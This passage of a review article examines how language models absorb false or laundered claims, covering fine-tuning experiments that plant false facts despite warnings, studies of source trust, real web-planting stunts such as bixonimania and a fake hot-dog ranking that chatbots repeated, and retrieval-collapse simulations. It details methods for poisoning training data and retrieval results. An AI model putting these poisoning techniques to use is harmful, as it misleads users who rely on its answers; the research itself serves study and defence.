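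Wording and labels affect how easily a model can detect a copy. Kawada and Kellis repeated a message exactly, from the same tool, in consecutive turns. GPT-5.5 also handled exact repeats without difficulty, but a second paper with its own title, text and findings misled it. Gemini 2.5 Pro reacted less to identical text than to reworded text. These results suggest that the more capable models have some defence against obvious copies, and that copies that look like separate work are the greater danger. Llama 3.2, however, was more easily persuaded by identical reports than by reworded ones.

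The experiments also measured different things, including true-or-false verdicts, stated probabilities, the probabilities of particular answers and a mark for independent corroboration. Two of these measures can disagree within a single reply, as when Qwen3-8B counted five studies but reported lower confidence. No experiment varied the source, the wording, the presence of an opposing claim and the measure separately on the same models, so each of these explanations remains provisional.

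### What tests with invented facts cannot show

Using invented people and studies stops a model from answering from memory, but it also removes much of what a reader normally relies on. Metales and colleagues warn against reading their acceptance rates as those of a working fact-checker, since real articles contain several claims, caveats and background, and real outlets have reputations. Memory made a large difference in their test with known facts, where three copies led phi4 to accept only 24% of the false claims that contradicted what it probably knew, compared with 90% of those about invented people. People often ask chatbots about recent events and obscure subjects, which a model may know as little about as it did about the invented people, but the experiments don't measure how common such questions are.

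The models in these tests also had to judge using only the material in the prompt or in a small prepared network. A deployed assistant can run another search, open the company's press release or look up a trial's registration number. It may do better than the same model did in an experiment, but it may do worse if its search returns only copies of the same report.

Invented reports also differ from real ones in that the experimenters made the copies themselves, so repetition gave no evidence about whether a claim was true. With real news, an editor may decline to reprint a story that looks doubtful, in which case a widely reprinted claim would be somewhat more likely to be true than one that nobody picked up. A model trained on real news could have learned this pattern, and the experimenters would count it as a mistake. To find out how much weight reprints deserve, researchers would need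 real claims that somebody has since checked and a record of which outlets copied them and which turned them down.

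## Experiments on what training keeps of a claim's source

When a model answers from reports in its prompt, it can still read their source labels. When it recalls a claim from training, it no longer has the document, so a label can help only if the model learned it together with the claim. Most experiments on whether this happens use *fine-tuning*, in which researchers train a finished model further on a small set of documents. The much larger first round of training is called *pretraining*.

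### Why a label can get lost

Training adjusts the weights to reduce the model's error in predicting each word from the words before it. For a document with the words w₁ to wₙ, this error, called the loss, is:

loss = −[log P(w₁) + log P(w₂ | w₁) + … + log P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)]

The loss falls whenever the model gives a higher probability to the word that actually comes next.

Suppose a document begins with "The advertisement below is false" and goes on to say that a filter removes 99% of lead. To lower the loss, training has to make "99%" more likely at that point. The weights could make it likely only after such a warning, or whenever the filter comes up. Both predict the document equally well. They differ only when somebody asks about the filter without repeating the warning, and the document contains no such case. In the same way, a model can learn a claim without the words "the company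 said" that came with it.

The blog post *we should study the analogy between inoculation prompting* describes this as a failure to learn a conditional rule. It compares this with experiments that teach a model to misbehave only after a password. Researchers usually include conversations with neither the password nor the bad behaviour, which show the model what to do when the password is absent. A set of documents that all carry the same warning contains no equivalent examples.

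### Negation Neglect

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied how to plant false facts in models. They began every training document with a warning that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. The warning reduced belief in outlandish claims but had little or no effect on plausible ones. Yet models easily recognised such documents as false when asked to judge them directly.

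Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) tested much heavier warnings in *Negation Neglect*. They invented six claims, including that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics and that Queen Elizabeth II wrote a graduate-level textbook on Python programming. For each claim, they generated about 10,000 documents that presented it as true. They then added several sentences before and after each document, saying that the story was fabricated and that nobody should believe it.

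The main model was Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a large model with downloadable weights, and the researchers fine-tuned a separate copy for each claim. They tested each copy with 50 questions of four kinds, some designed to catch a model that repeated the claim without using it. Their "belief rate" is the share of answers that treated the claim as true.

Before fine-tuning, the average belief rate was 2.5%. Fine-tuning on documents without warnings raised it to 92.4%, and fine-tuning on documents with warnings raised it to 88.6%. The rate was similar even when a sentence before and after every mention of the claim said that it was false. When the documents with warnings were in the prompt instead, the belief rate was 15.3%. The model could use the warnings when they were in its prompt, but fine-tuning on them did not make it apply them later.

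Labels about the source did no better. Mayne and colleagues tested four other kinds of label on a smaller model from the same family, including labels that presented the documents as fiction, attributed them to an unreliable source or gave the claim a 3% chance of being true. Belief in the claim rose from 12.0% to above 97% with every kind of label. This is close to source laundering, because each document disclosed its weak origin but the trained model kept only the claim.

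Corrections helped somewhat. When the added text also gave the true version of events, for example that Noah Lyles had won the race, belief in the false claims rose to only 39.9%. It remained highest for the more plausible claims. A correction may work better than a bare denial because it gives the model another answer to learn.

The most effective change was to put the denial inside the claim's own sentence, as in "Ed Sheeran did not win the 100m gold". The researchers wrote new documents that treated the claim as a myth. Belief was 0% for one of the two claims tested and 7% for the other, that an invented man named Brennan Holloway was a dentist. Models denied this in open-ended answers but still wrote "dentist" when filling a gap in a sentence. When the researchers left words about dentistry out of the loss, belief fell to 1.6%. The remaining errors therefore seem to come from a simple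 association between the name and the job.

In a sentence of this kind, the model has to predict "did not win" right after the name, so the denial is part of what it learns about Sheeran. For the same reason, an attribution such as "the company says its filter removes 99%" might survive training better than a note at the top of the page, but the experiment did not test attributions.

### The researchers' explanation

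Mayne and colleagues tested whether a model could learn documents without treating their claim as true. They fine-tuned a model on documents about an invented 2015 eruption of Mount Vesuvius, with warnings attached. At the same time, they trained it on 150 questions about the claim, with answers from the original model that denied the eruption or didn't mention it. The model learned to reject the claim, and it predicted new documents of the same kind as well as a model trained without the questions, with the loss falling from 2.00 to 1.12 in both cases.

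When the researchers then removed the questions and continued training on the documents, belief in the eruption quickly rose. They concluded that models are biased towards storing claims as true, and that a solution consistent with the warnings exists but is unstable. They did not establish what causes the bias.

Slocum and colleagues had avoided the problem in one setup, where they fine-tuned a model on conversations in which an instruction called the facts false and told the model to pretend they were true. Once they removed the instruction, the model no longer expressed the beliefs. They suggest that training had changed how the model plays a role, not how it answers normally. The same instruction was less effective when they placed it above ordinary documents.

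In a short experiment that they left out of their paper, Mayne and colleagues described the claim in a paragraph in the user's message and excluded that paragraph from the loss. The model learned to write the documents without coming to believe the claim. Because it could take the claim from the message, training probably put less pressure on it to store the claim in its weights. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, also placed each claim in a tag before its document and excluded the tag from the loss. They added ordinary instructions without a tag, paired with the original model's answers, to keep the model's behaviour unchanged when no claim was supplied.

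### Objections from readers

Readers of an online summary of *Negation Neglect* doubted that the effect was general, and one asked why models don't think that Harry Potter is real. The researchers replied that many other documents make clear that he is a character in books and films. In a rough test, they had mixed documents asserting a claim with an equal number that denied it within the sentence, and belief in the more outlandish claims ended near zero. One of them had also trained a model on an invented earthquake that destroyed San Francisco, and the model sometimes dismissed the event as the plot of a disaster film. But he later suspected that the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, had been too low in those runs.

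A related objection is that fine-tuning concentrates on one claim, while pretraining mixes it with text on every other subject, including accurate reports of the same race. A model that predicted the false winner everywhere would do badly on those reports, so pretraining would favor keeping the two contexts apart. Readers also pointed out that the researchers had trained only an *adapter*, a small set of added weights. Changing the adapter's size had made little difference, but the researchers agreed that lower learning rates and training the whole model were worth testing.

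Some readers thought people behave in much the same way, since a heated denial can suggest that somebody believes the claim. Another reader pointed out that this does not explain why "the following is false" failed when a denial within the sentence worked. The researchers also said that, as far as they knew, warnings like theirs do cancel the effect of repetition in people, though they were unsure about the long term.

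In one reader's experiment, which used only one claim, attributing a story to a known novelist or quoting an expert who called it false seemed to work better than a plain warning. The reader later agreed that differences in phrasing largely explained the result.

### Changing the updates instead of the text

Penman (2026), in *Epistemic Goggles*, tried to repair the problem by leaving the documents alone and changing how the weights respond to them. The experiments used Qwen3-8B with an adapter. For an input x, each adapted part of the model computes

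output = W₀x + BAx

where W₀ holds the original weights, which stay fixed, and A and B are small matrices that fine-tuning adjusts. A separate network, the "Goggles", reads the input, the adapter's current output and the gradient, which indicates how to change the weights. It then adds a correction to the gradients for A and B. The Goggles are needed only during fine-tuning, and the finished adapter works like any other.

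To train the Goggles, Penman first gave the original model a prompt explaining that a claim was fictional and asked it questions. The training program then fine-tuned an adapter through the Goggles and had the resulting model answer without that prompt. It adjusted the Goggles to bring these answers closer to the original model's while keeping answers to unrelated questions unchanged. The training material covered about 4,000 invented subjects and four of Mayne and colleagues' six claims.

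Penman tested the result on the two remaining claims and on 74 new subjects. The table shows the percentage of answers that treated the claims as false. The documents in the two Goggles rows had no warnings.

| Training | Sheeran | Dentist | 24 invented novelists | 50 other inventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents without warnings | 22 | 30 | 1 | 7 |
| Documents with warnings | 22 | 0 | 1 | 12 |
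| Goggles, "fictional" | 94 | 76 | 89 | 94 |
| Goggles, named source | 99 | 90 | 93 | 98 |

For the last row, Penman trained the Goggles to attribute the documents to Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that had supposedly planted them as a test. The resulting models named Redwood in 79% of the answers that rejected the dentist claim and 10% of those that rejected the Sheeran claim, where fewer questions called for naming it. They never named it in reply to neutral questions. A model can therefore learn a source along with a claim, whether or not that source is the true one. Here it was false, because Mayne and colleagues had made both sets of documents.

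A simpler method did at least as well on these two claims. It trains the model on the documents and, at the same time, on answers from a copy that treats them as fictional. This method scored 95% on the Sheeran claim and 100% on the dentist claim, but it needs new questions and answers for every subject. The Goggles took about 190 hours of computing on high-end chips to train and could then be reused for other documents.

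Penman tested only one fairly small model, trained only adapters, and reports that the effect can disappear at lower learning rates. Each kind of label also needs its own Goggles. The greater obstacle for ordinary web text is that someone must know which documents are false, or where each document came from, before training begins.

### How much false text changes an answer

Most false text on the web carries no warning and appears alongside true text on the same subject. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) varied the proportions of true and false text in training data. They paired each of 52 well-established facts with a plausible false alternative, such as that the fastest animal is the tiger instead of the cheetah. They wrote both versions in several styles, including news, forum posts and academic prose, and continued training four Qwen2.5 models on the mixture. The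 largest model had 7 billion parameters (adjustable numbers).

With 10% false text, the models gave the false answer 5% to 9% of the time. That rate rose to 27% to 33% with 50% false text, and to over 55% for every model with 90% or more. The share of unclear answers changed little, so false answers mostly replaced correct ones. Individual answers often flipped suddenly after a long period without change.

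These are shares of documents, not of independent sources. All the false documents about the cheetah repeated one answer that the researchers had chosen, so they were in effect reworded copies of a single source. These copies alone were enough to change the models' answers. The experiment did not compare them with the same number of independent mistakes, and the documents gave the models little indication of which version to trust.

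The models could already give the correct answers before this training, which may be why false answers remained in the minority even with an equal mixture. Training would instill an obscure claim about a water filter more easily. On the other hand, the training text covered only these 52 subjects, making it far more concentrated than a normal update.

### Models that learned which source to trust

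An earlier experiment is more encouraging. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2024; first released in 2023) tested whether a source's track record affects how much a model later learns from it. The researchers replaced the names of famous people with random aliases and tagged each of two sources with a random string of letters.

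In the first of two stages, a model trained on definitions and, in separate documents, questions with answers. A definition with the reliable tag might state that "xyz" was Cleopatra, and the answers about xyz would be true of Cleopatra. A definition with the unreliable tag might state that "abc" was Socrates, but the answers about abc would be false of Socrates. The model could therefore use definitions with the reliable tag to predict the answers, while those with the unreliable tag pointed to wrong answers.

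The second stage contained only definitions of new aliases, some with the reliable tag and others with the unreliable one, and no answers to show which to believe. When the researchers then asked about the new aliases, the model, Pythia with 2.8 billion parameters, answered better about those that had come with the reliable tag. The difference was small on ordinary questions and larger when they asked for the person's name.

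This is called *implicit meta-learning*. Ordinary training changed how much the model learned from later text, although nobody had designed the training to do so. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) credits Berglund and colleagues with a similar finding in 2023.

A source's good record could also lend credibility to its false statements. When 95% of the aliases with the reliable source's tag had true definitions in the first stage, and 95% of those with the unreliable source's tag had false ones, the model absorbed false definitions from the reliable source more than true ones from the unreliable source. A false press release reprinted by a trusted newspaper would have the same advantage.

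The results were fragile in other ways. In the test that asked for names, definitions with a completely new tag did better than those with the reliable tag, and the researchers could not explain why. The effect also appeared only when the person's name came last in the definition. It was noticeable in models with 1 billion parameters or more and also appeared in LLaMA2-7B. All the language experiments used artificial data, and the researchers left a test on real training text for later work.

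In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) later studied more natural cues in models of about the same size. They fine-tuned LLaMA2-7B on conflicting biographies of 1,000 invented people. The model preferred details from newspaper-style text over those from novel-style text 63.9% of the time, and over those from social media-style text 60.7% of the time. In a separate set of Pythia models, the preference for newspaper style over social media style grew with model size.

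Li and colleagues also added made-up newspaper names and varied how often each newspaper agreed with the rest of the training text. The model came to prefer the newspaper that agreed more often, even on claims about people for whom there was no other evidence. When novel-style text agreed with the majority nine times out of ten, the model preferred it to newspaper style, reversing its usual preference.

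The majority in this experiment consisted of the same facts inserted into different templates, so the model could learn to trust a newspaper that agreed with what were in effect copies. On the real web, an outlet might gain trust in the same way by reprinting the most common version of every story, even without checking it.

These findings do not directly contradict *Negation Neglect*. The reliable tag helped a model predict answers in other documents, so learning to use it could reduce training loss. A warning attached to one invented claim does not help the model predict other documents. Mayne and colleagues suggested that models might learn to take warnings into account if training included many false claims with warnings, and other documents explaining that the claims were false. Their small trial of this idea had mixed or negative results.

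Some evidence suggests that training on varied claims helps a model learn what a label means. Sutradhar and Roger trained a model on documents about many different claims, each with its claim in a tag, and then put a new claim in the tag. On simple questions, the share of answers that treated the new claim as the model's own knowledge rose from 9% without training to 65% after 100 training claims and 86% after 10,000. Their tag marked claims the model should accept, though, and learning to doubt a claim may be harder.

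Krasheninnikov et al. and Li et al. tested language models no larger than about 7 billion parameters, while Mayne et al.'s main model had 397 billion. If that model had learned a strong general tendency to discount unreliable sources during pretraining, the warnings should have had more effect. Mayne et al. infer that any such tendency is either weaker than researchers had expected or does not extend to labels like theirs.

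### From fine-tuning to pretraining

Fine-tuning studies can show that a certain kind of text is enough to produce an effect. *Negation Neglect* shows that a large model can learn a claim despite a clear warning on every document that contains it. This finding matters to developers who fine-tune models on synthetic documents, as some already do to shape a model's values. The paper does not show how often models lose the source of a web claim during pretraining.

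These experiments differ from pretraining in how much other text accompanies a claim. Penman mixed the Sheeran and dentist documents with an equal amount of ordinary text, and the warnings still failed. But that left half the training text about one claim, whereas in pretraining a false story may appear a few dozen times among billions of documents. No study here reproduced the learning rates or duration of pretraining either. Developers also train the model afterwards to answer questions, which could strengthen or weaken what it learned about sources.

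The labels in these experiments also differ from those in ordinary web text. *The SMeL Test* (2025) points out that pretraining text generally has no separate record of its source, so a model has to distinguish sources mainly by style. Few web pages are labeled as entirely false. Attributions within a sentence are much more common, and none of these experiments measured how well they survive training.

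Retracted papers offer a more natural test, because a journal often leaves the paper online and adds a short notice at the top. In rough early trials, Mayne and colleagues found models that repeated a retracted paper's conclusions when asked about its subject, but said it had been retracted when asked about the paper itself. They could not be sure this happened because the models ignored the notice, since the training text might also have included copies from before the retraction and news stories based on them. They suggested searching the pretraining text of Olmo, a model whose developers publish its training data, for a case without such copies.

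## False claims followed into chatbots and back into print

Nobody knows exactly where most claims on the web began or how many pages had repeated them before a chatbot did. A few researchers and journalists have avoided this problem by publishing a claim they invented. They know its origin and date, so they can recognise it wherever it turns up.

### Bixonimania

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, wanted to show her students how text on the web ends up in a chatbot's answers. In early 2024, she and her team invented bixonimania, a condition in which blue light from screens supposedly turns the eyelids pink. They wrote two posts on the blogging site Medium and put two papers on a preprint server, where researchers share work before peer review. She explained in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*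 that she posted about the condition on several sites to make it look credible. She also made up a university and a lead author because she expected both to add credibility.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 March 2024 | The first blog post uses the name |
| April 2024 | Three chatbots treat the condition as real |
| 26 April 2024 | The first preprint appears |
| 6 May 2024 | The second preprint appears |
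| 30 March 2026 | The medical journal *Cureus* retracts a paper that cited a preprint |
| 7 April 2026 | *Nature* reports the experiment |
| 10 April 2026 | The server withdraws the second preprint |

Anyone who read the papers in full would have noticed the hoax. The lead author's name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, translates roughly as "lying loser", and at least one paper stated outright that it was made up. The second preprint, *Bixonimania* (2024), calls its participants "made-up" several times and thanks the "Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation for its work in advanced trickery". It also contains errors a specialist would spot. It gives "blue light" wavelengths of 500 to 700 nanometres, which is green to red, and lists participants with skin types Q and Z on a scale that runs from I to VI.

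But the plainest admissions are in the methods section and the acknowledgements. Apart from a joke in the title about an "r-BS design", the opening looks much like a real trial's, with a control group and a highly significant result. A person or program that read only the title and abstract would have missed the word "made-up".

Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* recounts *Nature*'s findings on how chatbots answered in April 2024. Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition". Google's Gemini attributed it to too much blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms matched it.

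Some of the questions named the condition, while others only described eyelids discoloured by blue light. Answers to the second kind are much better evidence that a model drew on the planted text. A model asked about bixonimania by name may make up a description to fit, which could explain Copilot's vague answer. But a model that gives the name in reply to a list of symptoms almost certainly got it from the planted text or a copy, because the team invented the word.

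Osmanovic Thunström describes one such exchange. The chatbot first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. It raised bixonimania, the fake disease, only after she had ruled out other explanations and mentioned long hours at a screen.

It is less certain whether the condition reached the chatbots' answers through training or retrieval. Osmanovic Thunström had training in mind, since she expected her posts to be picked up by Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive of web pages that many developers train on. The dates suggest that the earliest answers relied on retrieval, because they appeared within seven weeks of the first blog post, and developers usually need months to collect text, train a model and release it. The second preprint did not exist yet, and the first could have influenced only answers from the last days of April. By 2025, when ChatGPT could still suggest the condition, newer models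 might also have learned the name in training. Asking the same model with search turned off would help to distinguish the two routes.

Several chatbots began giving corrected answers after the *Nature* report. This doesn't show that the models had become better at spotting a forged paper, since a system that searched for bixonimania could now find news stories explaining the hoax.

### From a preprint into a journal

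*Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, the *Cureus* paper, studied 250 patients with dark skin around their eyes. According to Osmanovic Thunström, it cited her team's work and described bixonimania as an emerging condition of this kind. The study also found that patients with severe darkening spent an average of 6.6 hours at screens, compared with 3.1 hours for those with mild darkening. Bixonimania, which was said to be caused by screens, would have been convenient to cite alongside this result, although that may not be why the authors chose it.

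This was source laundering, because readers of *Cureus* saw a reference in a peer-reviewed journal and not the preprint's funding statement, which named Sideshow Bob. The journal later retracted the paper. The preprint server took slightly longer to withdraw the second preprint (Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep, 2024), giving "fabricated and non-authentic content" as the reason. By then the preprint had been online for 23 months.

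The citation shows that the claim got past the paper's authors, reviewers and editors, but not how the authors came across it. Smithsonian magazine infers that they had not read the preprint, and Osmanovic Thunström connects such errors to researchers' growing reliance on AI. Both explanations are plausible, but the printed reference would look the same if the authors had copied it from another paper, as researchers did long before chatbots, or had searched the preprint server and read only the abstract.

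Osmanovic Thunström also believes that the journal's citation made chatbots more likely to treat the disease as real. Confirming this would require comparing the same models' answers to the same questions before and after the *Cureus* paper appeared. A model that retrieved both papers would at least have had text that appeared to come from two research groups discussing one condition.

The second preprint also had invented references. Three of its nine references have bixonimania in their titles. Two of these are dated 2023, but the name first appeared in March 2024, so neither paper can have existed on its stated date. A reader who judged the disease by the number of references would have found a small literature on it, all written by the people who had made up the disease.

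Other authors may copy references like these without looking for the papers, and a citation index that builds entries from reference lists may then create a record for a paper that nobody wrote. Each further citation makes the record look more trustworthy. Something similar happened on Wikipedia with the Brazilian aardvark, except that these papers don't exist, so any author who tried to open one would discover the problem.

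Osmanovic Thunström said that fake references in academic papers were increasing exponentially. She suspects that other authors cited her preprints and that reviewers caught those citations before publication, but acknowledges that nobody can know, because published papers show only the citations that reviewers missed.

### The hot-dog champion

A test by Thomas Germain, a BBC technology reporter, shows more clearly how a false claim gets into a chatbot's answer. According to Search Engine Journal, in February 2026 he spent 20 minutes writing an article called "The best tech journalists at eating hot dogs" for his personal website. It ranked him first, citing a South Dakota championship that never took place. The rest of the list mixed invented reporters with real ones who had agreed to appear.

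Within 24 hours, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini app and Google's AI Overviews (the summaries above its search results) were repeating the ranking. Anthropic's chatbot Claude did not. The answers must have come from retrieval, even though the security writer Bruce Schneier discussed the case under the title *Poisoning AI Training Data* (2026). A day is far too short for a developer to train a new model on a blog post and release it. Futurism also describes the trick as exploiting live searches for information missing from a model's training data.

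This was source laundering without circular reporting, because a single page was enough. Germain said in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that people who saw him call himself the world's best on his own website might suspect bias. The same claim in an AI answer seems to come from Google or OpenAI, and many people don't open the link, if there is one.

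Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points out that hardly anyone had ever searched for Germain's subject, so no other page competed with his. Google told the BBC that such gaps in the available information can lead to poor results and that it was working to keep AI Overviews from appearing in these cases. Another of Germain's inventions still appeared in an AI Overview when Scientific American interviewed him. The host searched for the best traffic police at hula-hooping, and the overview described a Portland sergeant who directed traffic with hoops.

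Katie Notopoulos, a reporter at Business Insider, tried to take Germain's title with an article about a later contest in Paris, but the AI answer still named Germain as champion. Germain suspects his claim had an advantage because it had also appeared in several blog posts and in his BBC article, which said it was false. If he is right, the debunking helped the claim just as another copy would have. But coverage of the hoax could also correct an answer. On 25 February an anonymous commenter on Schneier's site posted a reply from the chatbot Grok that correctly called Germain's article "deliberately fake". These are single answers from different systems, so they don't show which effect is more common.

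In May 2026 Google added a sentence to its spam policies saying they also cover AI answers in its search engine, Search Engine Roundtable's *Google* (2026) reported. Google described this as a clarification of rules it already enforced, according to eWeek's *Google AI Search Manipulation Sparks New Spam Crackdown*.

### A Google update that never happened

In 2025 Lily Ray, who runs a search engine consultancy, asked Perplexity, an AI search engine, for the latest news in her field. It falsely told her that Google had just released a "September 2025 'Perspective' Core Algorithm Update". Core updates are broad changes to how Google ranks pages, and Google announces them on a public list. Ray knew that Google had not given one a name in years. The two pages Perplexity cited were posts on marketing agencies' blogs that she judged to be AI-written.

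Other agencies have described the same update. LeadAdvisors' *Google September Core Update*, last revised in March 2026, gives the update's code name as "Perspective", and Publisher Collective's *Google's September 2025 Update* advises publishers on how to respond to it. Perplexity may have cited different pages. To a reader or a retrieval system, these look like two companies' reports on an event in their own industry, and neither description shows where the name came from.

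In Search Engine Journal's *The AI Slop Loop* (2026), Ray offers a working theory that one AI-written article hallucinated a detail and automated sites copied it from one another until chatbots had several pages to cite. She documented the false answer and the two posts behind it, but did not trace the posts to a first article or establish which site had copied which. Months later, chatbots were still explaining how the update had changed search rankings, although Ray found that a model might concede the point when she questioned it further.

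In January 2026 she also planted a claim of her own, publishing an AI-generated article on her blog about another nonexistent core update, which Google had supposedly approved "between slices of leftover pizza". AI Overviews repeated the claim within 24 hours and connected the pizza to Google's real problems answering questions about pizza in 2024. ChatGPT repeated it too, but pointed out that it didn't match Google's official announcements. Ray deleted the article after other sites began to pick it up.

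Ray argues that AI search treats repetition as consensus. Her test doesn't support this, because AI Overviews repeated the January update when her blog was the only source for it. Repetition may matter more when pages disagree, as it did in several of the experiments with invented reports, but neither of her cases tested that.

Something Inc., a company that writes about marketing, has since retold the story, crediting Ray with inventing the "Perspectives" update and spreading it through a handful of AI-generated posts. This version combines the claim she found with the one she planted. Anyone who relied on it would think the first update had a known origin and was a harmless test.

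### What planted claims can and cannot show

A planted claim can prove that a route exists from a false source to a chatbot's answer. The chatbots could not have learned about bixonimania from a genuine medical source, because there was none. Germain's and Ray's tests also show that retrieval can carry a claim from a personal website into an answer in less than a day.

These cases cannot show how often this happens, partly because failed attempts rarely become news. Notopoulos's failure is known because she was a reporter copying a famous stunt. A marketing agency that failed to get chatbots to repeat its false claims would have little reason to mention it. The testers also chose subjects with almost no competing pages. Someone who keeps rephrasing a question until the false claim appears will make such answers seem more common than they are.

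Even without these problems, one attempt would be too few to estimate a success rate. If Germain had chosen his subject at random, one success would still be compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true rate anywhere from 2.5% to 100%. Repeating the test later doesn't solve this, because publicity about the first attempt changes what the system retrieves.

To measure how often chatbots repeat planted claims, researchers would have to plant many claims on subjects chosen by a fixed rule, including subjects that already have plenty of reliable pages. They would then ask each system the same questions several times and publish the failures as well as the successes. For medical claims, this would mean putting a lot of false health advice on the public web. Osmanovic Thunström consulted doctors and patients about the risks of planting one fake disease.

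### Models that retrieve their own answers

Simulations avoid this harm because the planted pages never reach the public web. Druck and Smith ran 1,528 simulations for *RAG Collapse* (2026) to find out what happens when a model retrieves articles based on its own earlier answers. Both work for Graphite, which Axios describes as a digital marketing agency (*AI hasn't overtaken human writers online*, 2026). Graphite has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells advice on AI search, but the researchers have published their raw data.

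Each simulation began with a question and the pages that ChatGPT or Google's AI Overviews had cited for it. The model read these pages and answered ten times. It then expanded one or more of the answers into online articles, with instructions not to change the content, and answered another ten times with the articles among its documents. This continued for up to 30 rounds. The simulations differed in how the new articles reached the model:

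- In *Replace All*, they replaced every document in each round.
- In *Replace One*, one article replaced one original page in each round.
- In *Search*, one article joined a growing collection in each round, and a search program picked the ten most relevant passages.

Druck and Smith defined collapse in two ways. For questions that compare named things, such as the best restaurants in San Francisco, a round had collapsed if all ten answers listed exactly the same ones. For more general questions, such as how to improve one's personal branding, a round had collapsed if GPT-5.2 compared ten pairs of answers and judged that both answers in every pair meant the same thing. The researchers left out factual questions, for which identical answers may simply be correct.

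By this measure, 1,216 simulations (79.6%) had collapsed in their final round. The table combines results for both question types and all models.

| Simulation | Runs | Collapsed in first round | Collapsed in last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace All | 158 | 13% | 89% |
| Replace One | 368 | 7% | 87% |
| Search | 1,002 | 8% | 75% |

Some questions produced uniform answers in the first round, before the researchers added any of the model's own articles. When they ran the process without adding any, the answers varied only as much as expected by chance.

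Collapse measures how similar the answers are, and ten identical answers can all be good. None of these questions had a single correct answer. But luck partly determined which answers survived. In one simulation about the best video games of all time, *Half-Life* appeared in all ten answers at first and in none by the end. In nine runs of a question about the best streamers on Twitch, a video platform, different names survived each time.

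A single model-written article had a surprisingly large effect. After one round of Replace One, when the model had written only 10% to 20% of the documents, 22.8% of GPT-5.2 Chat's comparison questions had collapsed. After one round of Replace All, when it had written every document, 28.7% had collapsed.

The model also cited its own articles at a higher rate than the original pages. At that stage of Replace One, it cited 38.9% of its own articles, compared with 9.4% of the original pages that a detector classed as AI-written and 7.4% of those classed as human-written. GPT-5.2 rated the model's articles higher on most measures of quality, but the higher ratings did not explain the whole difference. Among documents with top marks for directness, organisation and relevance, the model cited 38.2% of its own and 13.3% of the others.

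The model cited an article based on an answer four to five times as often as it cited the original pages, even though the article was only a copy. Druck and Smith suggest that models favour their own work, but they could not tell whether the content or the style was responsible. The model may also cite the article more often because it combines points from several pages and so can support more of the next answer.

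The 79.6% rate applies only to these simulations. The researchers added no new human writing as the rounds went on, and in Replace All and Replace One the model's articles always reached the prompt. They also removed web addresses, so the model could not favour a publisher it recognised. They ran most questions only once in each setup, and newer models have since replaced the ones they tested. They don't claim to have shown that answers on the real web are already collapsing.

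The presence of AI-written text was not enough to cause collapse, since the detector classed about four in ten of the original pages for GPT-5.2's comparison questions as AI-written and few of those questions had collapsed at the start. The researchers did not test what happens when one model repeatedly retrieves another's articles. They note that a person who asks a chatbot for the best films and then writes an article around its list may have much the same effect. AI-text detectors would not flag that article, because a person wrote every sentence.

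## Audits of the sources that deployed assistants cite

Auditors estimate how often chatbots rely on poor sources by asking several chatbots a fixed list of questions and checking the pages their answers cite. The rates they find range from a few per cent to about three-quarters, largely because the audits use very different questions.

### Pages written by AI

In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. The questions came from real users of AI search tools, so they are closer to everyday use than most audit questions. The researchers kept only English-language questions relevant to the United States.

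The four assistants cited 26,266 different pages. The researchers could extract the text of 19,154 and ran it through Pangram, a commercial program that classifies text by whether a model wrote it. Pangram labelled 3,056 of them, or 16%, as AI-written. Copilot had the highest share at 27.8%, followed by Gemini at 14.7%, Perplexity at 9.4% and ChatGPT at 7.3%. The paper's page counts don't quite match these percentages, but they rank the assistants in the same order.

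The detector makes mistakes, which change the estimate. If a share p of the pages is AI-written, then

share labelled as AI = p × (1 − miss rate) + (1 − p) × false-alarm rate

Pangram made no errors on 200 human texts and 200 AI texts that the researchers had prepared, but it missed 33 (31.4%) of 105 recent articles from seven sites that journalists had identified as AI-written. If it misses the same share of AI-written pages among those cited and never flags a human-written one, then p, the share of cited pages that are AI-written, is 0.16/0.686, or about 23%. If it also wrongly flags 5% of human-written pages, p is about 17%. The 16% is therefore probably too low, unless people wrote some of the articles on those seven sites, which would make the true miss rate lower than 31.4%. The calculation also leaves out the 27% of pages that the researchers could not read, many of them PDFs and videos.

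Originality.ai, which sells an AI-text detector and so has a commercial interest in the subject, estimated that 10.4% of the pages cited in Google's AI Overviews were AI-generated. Its estimate covers a different product and uses a different detector from the 16% figure, so the gap between the two is weak evidence that Google picks its sources better.

The concern with AI-written pages is that they may be only reworded copies, though they can be accurate, and a scientist may have used a model just to polish the English of a sound paper. Allaham and Diakopoulos did not test how many of the labelled pages were copies. But 28 came from Factually, which describes itself as an "AI-powered research tool", so a chatbot that cites it is citing another AI system's answer. Blocking a few sites would achieve little, because the labelled pages were spread over 1,754 sites, two-thirds of which had only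 one.

ChatGPT has also cited Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by AI from Elon Musk's company xAI. Readers can request changes to it but cannot edit it. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT found to be sourcing data from AI-generated content* describes tests by The Guardian in which GPT-5.2 used Grokipedia for uncommon subjects, such as Iranian politics and the British historian Richard Evans. Like the hot-dog champion, these subjects have few competing pages. The Guardian's examples show that ChatGPT used the encyclopedia, but they don't show how often.

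### The Pravda network

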